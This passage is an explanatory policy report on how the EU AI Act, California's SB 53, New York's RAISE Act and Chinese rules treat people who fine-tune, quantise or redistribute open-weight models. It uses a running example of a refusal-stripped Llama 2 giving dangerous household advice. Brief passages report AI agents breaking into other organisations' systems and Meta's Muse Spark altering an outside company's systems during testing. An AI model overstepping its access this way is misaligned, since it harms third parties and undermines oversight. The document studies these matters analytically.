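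Download figures give this some support. Hugging Face's March report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* finds that 50 accounts receive 80.22% of downloads, and a small office could keep in touch with 50 account holders. But covering nearly all downloads takes more work than it used to. In the 2024 study, 1% of the hub was about 3,500 models, while the 1.5% that account for 99.2% of downloads today are about 44,000.

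A regulator would also have to choose the list by something other than total downloads. A list ranked that way would begin with search components such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and include many old models, since 13 of the 25 most downloaded date from 2022 and none from 2026. Hugging Face finds that interest in a new model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so interest could fade before anyone noticed the model's download total. Lambert and Brand's list of about 1,500 language models would be a better starting point because they chose the models for influence rather than raw numbers. But it leaves out derivatives, from which someone may have removed the safeguards.

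The harder objection is that harm doesn't rise in step with downloads. It may do so for accidental faults. If a popular model gives bad medical advice, the number of people hurt should rise with the number of people using it, so monitoring popular models catches most of the harm. But the firm behind the household app downloads the second user's compressed model only once, builds it into a product and serves thousands of customers from that copy. The model that told a customer to mix two cleaning products could therefore still be among the 85.6% on the hub.

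Download counts cannot reveal deliberate misuse, because a fraudster needs only one copy of a model. WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, appeared on criminal forums in 2023. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an openly released model from 2021, and charged customers for access. The seller's copy would appear in the hub's figures as, at most, one download of GPT-J among a great many. A list of popular models would have included GPT-J but would not have helped anyone identify the seller.

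The 98.5% of repositories outside the popular group receive only 0.8% of the hub's downloads, but that is still at least 12 million, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone has 1.55 billion. Most of those 12 million were probably downloads of student exercises, test uploads and abandoned experiments, and some were automated. The download count would not show which of the remaining models somebody had altered to do damage, and in many cases the model's page would not either.

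## Who is the legal producer of a modified model under the EU AI Act?

Someone who modifies an open-weight model almost never becomes its legal producer, or "provider", under the AI Act. The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change is so large that hardly any hobbyist or small firm could afford it. The company that trained the base model remains the provider of the version it released, and usually nobody has to document the changes others make later.

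Most of this section is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Who counts as a provider

A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away. The European Commission's examples include uploading the model to a public hub, offering it through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's machines and building it into a phone app. If a developer uploads a model to a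 hub that another company runs, the developer, not the hub, is the provider.

The Act can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission's examples of this include internal use that is essential for providing a service to others.

Whether a hobbyist places a model on the market depends largely on whether they supply it as part of a "commercial activity". The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general manual on EU product law, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists do not in principle count as commercial. The test is how regularly someone supplies the product and with what intention. A student who posts one model for fun may therefore never place it on the market, while one who posts new models every week to attract paying clients probably does. The Commission lists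 uploading a model to a hub as an example of placing it on the market, but does not say when a hobbyist's uploads become commercial.

The provider's duties also depend on the model being general-purpose. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, which are hard to check, so the European Commission uses a number. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts this estimate of the training compute C:

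C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. The factor of 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections.

For Llama 2 70B, the calculation is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23, more than eight times the threshold. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of cards by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In its example for A100s, the cards Meta used, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. With Meta's 1.72 million card-hours, that gives 9.3 × 10^23 for Llama 2 70B, 11% more than the first method and well within the 30% error the Commission allows.

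The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, falls almost exactly at the 10^23 threshold. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22. The hardware method, using the 184,320 card-hours Meta reported, gives 9.95 × 10^22, half a percent below the threshold. Meta could reasonably treat the model as outside the rules, but the margin is smaller than the permitted error.

Two of the European Commission's examples show that the line doesn't follow model size. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, is above it at 1.3 × 10^23, and one with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, is below it at 7.5 × 10^22. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Llama 2 7B would qualify on that description. The line is only indicative, so the Commission can count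 a model below it that turns out to be unusually versatile, or leave out a model above it that can only transcribe speech.

### Volunteers and models that exclude the EU

If a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model, the European Commission usually regards the consortium's coordinator as the provider. The consortium itself may be the provider instead, depending on the case.

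Treating the coordinator of a joint training run as the provider works when the coordinator is a company. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using machines supplied over the internet by about 30 contributors. Prime Intellect organised the run and published the model, so it would be the provider, although the training used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the European Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose AI models.

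Now suppose that 300 volunteers, with no company involved, lend their graphics cards to train a model of the same size on 3 trillion tokens. The model takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold, though the average volunteer contributed only 6 × 10^20. One volunteer wrote the training software, another runs the server that combines everyone's corrections, and a third uploads the finished weights under the project's name. Any of them could be called the coordinator. If the project itself is the provider, officials need a person to answer for it. When a provider has no legal personality, whoever may represent it by law or under its statutes must answer information requests, according to the European Commission's text of Article 91. A group that met in a chat room has no statutes, and it may not have placed the model on the market if giving it away was not a commercial activity.

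The guidelines also cover models released only outside the EU. If an American company releases such a model and a second company builds it into an app that it sells in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the American company as its provider. But if the American company has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that built the app becomes the model's provider.

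The Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU in this way, along with the UK and South Korea, in the licence for several of its Hunyuan models. Meta grants no rights to Llama 4 to people who live in the EU or companies based there, but it lets people in the EU use products that others have built with the model. An American firm could therefore sell EU customers an app built on Llama 4, so Meta has probably not excluded the EU clearly enough to stop being the provider.

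This exception gives officials someone they can reach, but often someone who knows little about how the model was made. A small firm that builds a Hunyuan model into an app for European customers would have to document the training of a model it did not train and summarise data it has never seen. In practice its only lawful choice may be to use another model. The firm is also unlikely to notice the exclusion if it downloaded a stranger's converted copy whose page doesn't mention the original licence.

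### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the changed version. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most advanced models. Its indicator is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The rule covers downstream modifiers, who act independently of the original provider. Who controls the weights may matter when a customer fine-tunes a model through its owner's online service, but someone modifying an open-weight model has their own copy of the weights.

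Training Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more than a third of that, 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, to pass the threshold. If the hobbyist in the household-app example fine-tuned it with three passes over 100 million tokens, the same formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 300 million, or about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. On H100s running at half their peak speed, at the April 2026 rental price, that job would cost about $180, and reaching the threshold would cost about $390,000.

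If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an original that counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is a third of 10^25. For any other model it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. The table applies both the usual rule and this fallback to the hobbyist. It applies only the fallback to Qwythos-9B, assuming one training pass over its 500 million tokens of Claude output.

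| Modification | Compute used (FLOP) | Line to cross (FLOP) | How far short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's Llama 2 70B, original compute known | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^23 | About 2,200 times |
| Hobbyist's Llama 2 70B, original compute unknown | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 260 times |
| Qwythos-9B, original compute unknown | 2.7 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 1,200 times |

The fallback is oddly strict for larger models. Someone who modifies Llama 2 70B and cannot find Meta's figures is subject to a threshold more than eight times lower than someone who can find them. The difference has no practical effect for a hobbyist.

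The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original maker did. For Llama 2 that is about 667 billion tokens, whichever size the modifier starts from. The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, and in that respect the rule works. But the rule gets looser as companies train on more text. Two of the Commission's example models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so their threshold is 12 trillion. Someone who trained on one trillion further tokens would become the provider of a modified Llama 2 but not of a modified version of either of those models.

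### Who answers for the household app

The second user only quantised the hobbyist's version, which involves no training, so the rule doesn't apply to that user. Merging involves no training either. The Commission counts the compute behind the merged weights when it decides whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, but it doesn't say whether a modifier who merges models takes on that compute under the one-third rule. Even under the strict reading, a hobbyist who merged two fine-tuned versions like the one above would take on only about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

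Reposting the file doesn't make the second user a provider, because "placing on the market" covers only the first time a model becomes available in the EU. The Act's distributor category covers finished AI systems, not models.

The firm is the provider of the app, which is an AI system, but not of the model inside it. The Act requires the firm to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists no category that household tips would obviously fit. Those duties will not start before December 2027. The law on compensation for the injured customer is separate, and the Commission's guidelines do not apply to it.

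Meta is the provider of the original Llama 2 70B. The European Commission treats later development as part of the same model only if the provider does it or has it done, so Meta does not have to document the hobbyist's fine-tuning. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain these models, and they may leave out information about the training data that no longer exists if they disclose and justify the gap.

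So in December 2026, nobody in the chain yet has to provide the AI Office with documentation on the model that told a customer to mix the cleaning products. From August 2027, Meta will have to provide it for the original model, but that documentation won't describe the change that led to that advice.

### Is a third the right line?

The practical argument for a high threshold is that so many people modify models. Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives by August 2026. If everyone who made one became a provider, each would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the AI Office would have to supervise people it didn't know about. The European Commission also relies on the Blue Guide, under which a product counts as new only after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission expects a modifier who uses a third of the original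 compute to have used a lot of data as well, which makes the copyright duties relevant. It concedes that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. DeepSeek turned its base model into R1, which reasons far better, for about 5% of what the base model's final training run cost. DeepSeek made both models, so it was the provider anyway, but another developer who did the same to someone else's model would have stayed well below the one-third threshold.

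DeepSeek distilled R1 into another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and made it much better at graduate-level science questions. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek would have needed about 6 trillion to exceed the one-third threshold. It used about 800,000 examples, which would total only 8 billion tokens even if each were 10,000 tokens long.

The European Commission could still decide that such a change in capabilities is significant, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. But in its public answers to common questions, it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A developer who relied on that sentence could fairly complain if the Commission later applied the broader test.

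The broader test wouldn't cover the hobbyist either. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals barely changes its generality or most of its capabilities, and the Act doesn't associate Llama 2 with systemic risk. Yet this fine-tuning may have led to the dangerous answer.

Several people's modifications can together exceed the one-third compute threshold even if none does so alone. Suppose four people in turn each train the previous person's version of Llama 2 on another 200 billion tokens. Each uses 10% of the original compute, so together they use 40%. The guidelines compare each modification with "the original model" and don't explain how to treat such a chain. Few hobbyists could afford even one of these steps, so for now the problem mostly concerns companies and research groups.

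A lower threshold might burden modifiers less than the Commission's caution suggests. When a modifier becomes a provider, the European Commission limits its duties to the modification. The modifier documents the changes and the new training data, and the copyright policy and data summary cover only that data. For the hobbyist, this could be a page naming the base model and the source of the 100 million tokens. That page would help the firm find out what it had downloaded, if the hobbyist was willing to write it, but the duty would not help trace an uploader who wants to stay hidden.

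### What the open-source exemption lifts

Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They need not write the technical file for the AI Office or the separate information for firms that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative inside it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

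The Act's test for open-source models is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition but stricter than the everyday use of "open source". Anyone must be able to get the model without paying, and the published usage information must cover its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a separate commercial licence for some uses, or restrict use above a certain number of users.

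Llama 2's licence does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption because of its user-number clause, so Meta will have to write the full technical file for Llama 2 70B. The clause required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out to ask Meta for a separate licence. The licence also forbade using the model's output to improve other language models, a restriction the Commission would probably not accept under its reading of free use. The ban on dangerous uses is less of a problem because a licence may contain proportionate safety terms.

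Kimi K2 is a harder case because Moonshot requires very large commercial users to display the model's name in their product. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the maker but rejects restrictions triggered by user numbers, and Moonshot's condition has elements of both. The Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence clearly pass the licence test, so Alibaba needs no EU representative for those below the systemic-risk line, even though Qwen is the most copied family.

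The provider may not make money from access to the model either. Requiring users to hand over personal data counts as monetisation, unless the data is used only for the model's security. The European Commission accepts checks on who is downloading the model if they are reasonable safety measures and do not discriminate, for example by country of origin. A provider could therefore record who downloaded the weights and still qualify for the exemption, but it is not required to keep such a record.

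The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act's recitals. Open models contribute to research, innovation and growth, and a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been transparent. The second reason is weaker than it sounds because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is why the Commission keeps the copyright duties in place. It also doesn't necessarily reveal much about how the maker tested the model or what the tests found, and the exemption removes the technical file where that information belongs. The firm with the household app would have more use for the test results than for the architecture.

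For tracing, the representative is the more obvious loss. A representative must keep a copy of the technical file and the provider's contact details for the authorities, and these records are close to what an investigator wants. But the duty to appoint one only works on providers who are willing to comply, and a person who uploads a model under a pseudonym would not do so. The exemption mainly spares established foreign companies such as Alibaba, which officials already know how to find. Without a representative, officials may still struggle to make such a company answer.

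Small teams can meet the remaining duties. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries of training data. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss research model, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The three researchers found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. The sample is small, and the small teams that passed belong to organisations with staff and an address, but the results still undercut the claim that writing a summary is too much work.

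### The first requests for information

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a week earlier, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not this date. The AI Office already had informal contact with providers, and the Commission calls such technical dialogues its "first tool of choice".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The law firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The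 later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their weights from theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. Other questions concerned copyright and training data. According to Euractiv, these went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) attributes the same figure to a Commission spokesman, who was counting the recipients of both sets of questions. The two counts could both be right if nearly every recipient got the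 copyright questions and some also got the others. Mätzler's description of the questions on systemic risk as additional supports this reading.

The recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among them. The Commission has not named the recipients, and in October it was reviewing their replies. A request does not mean the company has broken the law. If a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second, after which the company risks a fine.

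OpenAI and Anthropic have since received further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that month.

Publishing a training summary is the duty most likely to bring an open-weight provider to the Commission's attention, since no licence removes it and anyone can check whether the summary is there. But the AI Office can only notice that a summary is missing if it knows the provider exists and owes one. Whether a provider owes one depends largely on compute, which the provider calculates for itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check such declarations, including compute figures,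 for the most advanced models. Modifiers of small models don't have to make a declaration. If a modifier wrongly concludes that the work took less than a third of the original compute, it sends nothing, and the AI Office has no file in which to find the mistake.

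## Why do laws on advanced AI leave small producers out?

Laws on advanced AI leave small producers out on purpose. Legislators wanted to regulate the few companies that train the most capable models, so they chose tests that only those companies meet, mostly based on training compute and the developer's revenue. The EU's one-third rule exempts almost everyone who modifies a model, and its stricter rules for the most capable models do not apply to most companies that train their own. China instead regulates services offered to the public, so its rules cover some small firms that the European and American laws miss.

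### The European threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

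Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities. A provider can argue that its model lacks them, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must adjust the threshold as technology changes.

At the April 2026 rental price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on H100s running at half their peak speed. Training Llama 2 70B took about a twelfth of that compute.

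### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, or about $140 million at the same price. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started training a model above that threshold, and who has used or intends to use that much compute. The total includes any fine-tuning the developer does after the original run. On the natural reading, when a hobbyist fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, the compute used to train the original does not count toward the hobbyist's total.

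Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

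SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

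The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Its penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that raised enough money to train a frontier model but earned under $500 million would have to publish its report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

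New York also comes closest to keeping a register of AI producers. Large frontier developers must file every name they do business under, their addresses and three contact people. Privately held ones must also list anyone who owns 5% or more. A file like this on the hobbyist in the household-app example would be very useful to an investigator, but the state will collect this information only from companies that are already easy to find.

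Other American proposals have copied the 10^26 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with the same compute and revenue tests, which died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. In Congress, the pending FRONTIER Act would cover only developers above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Depending on how courts read "developers", that could stop a state from regulating small producers that the federal law doesn't cover. One of the act's sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

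### China regulates the service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, contain no compute or revenue threshold. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). They do not cover companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

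A provider covered by the Measures is responsible for the content its service generates. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI but no compute threshold.

These rules apply to the small firm much more directly than the American ones do. If it offered the household app in China, it would be responsible for the advice about cleaning products even though it had trained nothing. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers that build on someone else's model were also supposed to use one already filed with the authorities, and a stranger's version of Llama 2 would not have been filed. It is less clear whether the rules cover the hobbyist, because uploading a file for others to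 run may not count as providing a service.

### Federal testing in the United States

The US federal government has no general law on advanced models. The main official text is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, and its section on testing does not mention compute thresholds or open weights.

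The exemption for open-weight models came two months later, at a closed-door meeting on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials told American AI companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing. The exemption seems to cover American open models too, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*) and still had not done so on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check the exemption's wording.

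An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the exemption to control of the weights. The maker of a closed model holds the weights and chooses the release date, so early testing is feasible. This argument works for open-weight models already on a hub, but not for unreleased ones, because their makers still control both and the testing in the order would take place before release.

A better explanation for the Chinese models is that their makers have little reason to volunteer. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, which Chinese companies don't care about. That doesn't explain an exemption for American companies. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) notes that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during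 a security test, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test version 1.2 less thoroughly because its weights will be public.

Critics of such testing say that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a test of the original shows little. MacCarthy answers that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That answer is only partly convincing, because the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer who fine-tunes it for harm. But a government test can measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. Such a measurement matters more for an open model, since nobody can recall the copies.

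### Who in the household-app example has duties?

The table applies each set of rules to the parties in the example: Meta, the hobbyist, the second user who quantised the model, and the firm that sells the app. It covers duties that come with making a model or offering it as a service, but not the EU's separate rules for finished AI systems.

| Rules | What triggers them | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
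| EU, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language or images | Meta, from August 2027 |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as California | Nobody |
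| China, Interim Measures | A generative AI service offered to the public in China | The firm, if it sells the app there |
| US federal testing | A classified test of hacking ability, for closed models whose makers volunteer | Nobody |

Meta may well be a large frontier developer because of its newer models, but its reports on those would not cover Llama 2. If the example had started with an open model trained using more than 10^26 operations, California would require a report from the company that trained it but not from the other three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that in New York, firms that only use, host, license or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers.

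The injury would probably not count as a critical safety incident either, because one poisoned customer is far below the 50-person threshold. California and New York also count any bodily injury that results from unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but an open licence usually authorises modification.

### Why draw the line so high?

A high threshold spares people paperwork they could not afford. Large developers in California must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. That is a minor expense for a company that spends $140 million on one training run. The hobbyist's fine-tuning cost about $180, and an hour with a lawyer could easily cost more.

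A compute threshold also leaves regulators with a short list of companies they can find, since anyone who spends millions of dollars on computing has suppliers, staff and a bank account. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, while Hugging Face hosted nearly three million model repositories a year later.

Developers can also estimate compute before training starts. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 works out to about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, one of the best-known models of 2025 was below California's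 threshold, but only OpenAI can confirm this.

Another argument for leaving small producers out is that small models lag behind large ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on one gaming card match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag holds, tests on today's largest models give some warning of what people will soon run at home. Regulators could use those months to fix vulnerable software or tell hospitals what to expect. This helps only if the frontier companies publish enough detail and somebody acts on it.

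In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need another law. A threshold set near the frontier makes sense if danger comes mainly from the newest abilities, which nobody has prepared for, but less sense if a certain level of ability stays dangerous after better models appear.

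### How capable models end up below the threshold

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, or anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years across the range. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, is already below both the EU's presumption and California's threshold, although the Commission could still designate it.

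As frontier companies use more compute, a fixed compute threshold can cover more and more companies that are no longer at the frontier. It can also miss efficient models that have the capabilities that alarmed legislators.

DeepSeek sharply improved Qwen2.5-32B by distilling its larger model R1 into it. Assuming a generous 8 billion tokens, one pass would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than 1/6,000 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and would cost about $2,100 at the April 2026 rental price.

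New York's legislators saw this problem, and their original bill, also published by the New York State Senate, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version the governor signed counted a distilled model only if its compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment dropped the clause.

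The $5 million minimum would have excluded cheap distillation. One training pass over the 500 million tokens of Claude output behind Qwythos-9B would cost about $40 in computing. The original wording would have covered Qwythos-9B if the Claude models that produced the data were above the threshold, but regulators would then have had to prove where the training data came from, which a developer using a pseudonym has good reason to hide.

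In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed techniques for improving a model after training, including fine-tuning and giving it tools. Most matched the gain from more than five times the training compute, and some matched the gain from up to 20 times as much, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one above California's threshold after a further 2 × 10^23 operations. California and New York both count the developer's own fine-tuning toward the total, but here that would add only 1%.

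None of the thresholds includes the computation used when people run a model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides how much computation to use. The maker cannot know that amount before release, so it could not count it toward a threshold.

### Would another test reach small producers?

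Lowering the threshold would cover more of the companies that train base models, such as Moonshot, but it could not sensibly cover the hobbyist. The hobbyist's fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, and even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models is nearly 800 times that amount. A threshold low enough to cover that job would be only about three times the compute a beginner uses to train a toy chatbot for $73. No compute threshold would apply to the second user, who did no training.

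Regulators could instead designate models by what they can do, as the Commission is allowed to and as the US order does for hacking. Open weights make this easier in one respect, because anyone can download and test a model without its maker's permission, as the UK's AI Security Institute could with GLM-5.2 after its release. But a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public, and nobody can test every new upload to Hugging Face. Testing a popular base model is practical, though the results may not hold for versions that other people have modified.

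The hobbyist's version would probably pass a capability test anyway, since removing refusals adds little ability. A test of what a model refuses would catch such changes, but it would also catch models that researchers make less restrictive for study.

A third proposal is to regulate companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested choosing companies by how much they spend on AI research and development. A company's duties would cover everything it builds, including models distilled cheaply from its larger ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already partly do this, because their revenue test applies to the company, but their main duties still concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

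The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further towards regulating companies, although it is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four requirements as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

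Several of these companies also publish open weights, so the Accord could improve the base models that small developers start from. But its controls include monitoring deployed models, which a company can do only on systems it can observe. Once Meta publishes a model, Meta's auditor can examine how the company tested it but cannot track a copy that a hobbyist downloads and changes.

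## Do published records show where a model came from?

Published records often show which family a model belongs to, but they rarely prove it, because the uploader writes them and nobody routinely checks them. European and American AI laws don't require the hobbyist or the second user in the household-app example to document anything. A regulator tracing the firm's file back to Llama 2 would depend on whatever those two people chose to post.

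### Who fills in the records

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019. On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file that begins with machine-readable fields for the base model, licence, training datasets and other details. The uploader can write anything below these fields or leave the rest blank.

Other records exist outside the hub. The EU requires providers to supply a training-data summary, but this requirement covers almost no one who modifies a model. A firm can also give customers or auditors a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe models and datasets, but *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that no tool fills them in automatically. Anyone who compiles a bill of materials for a downloaded model has to copy the information from the model card, including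 any mistakes.

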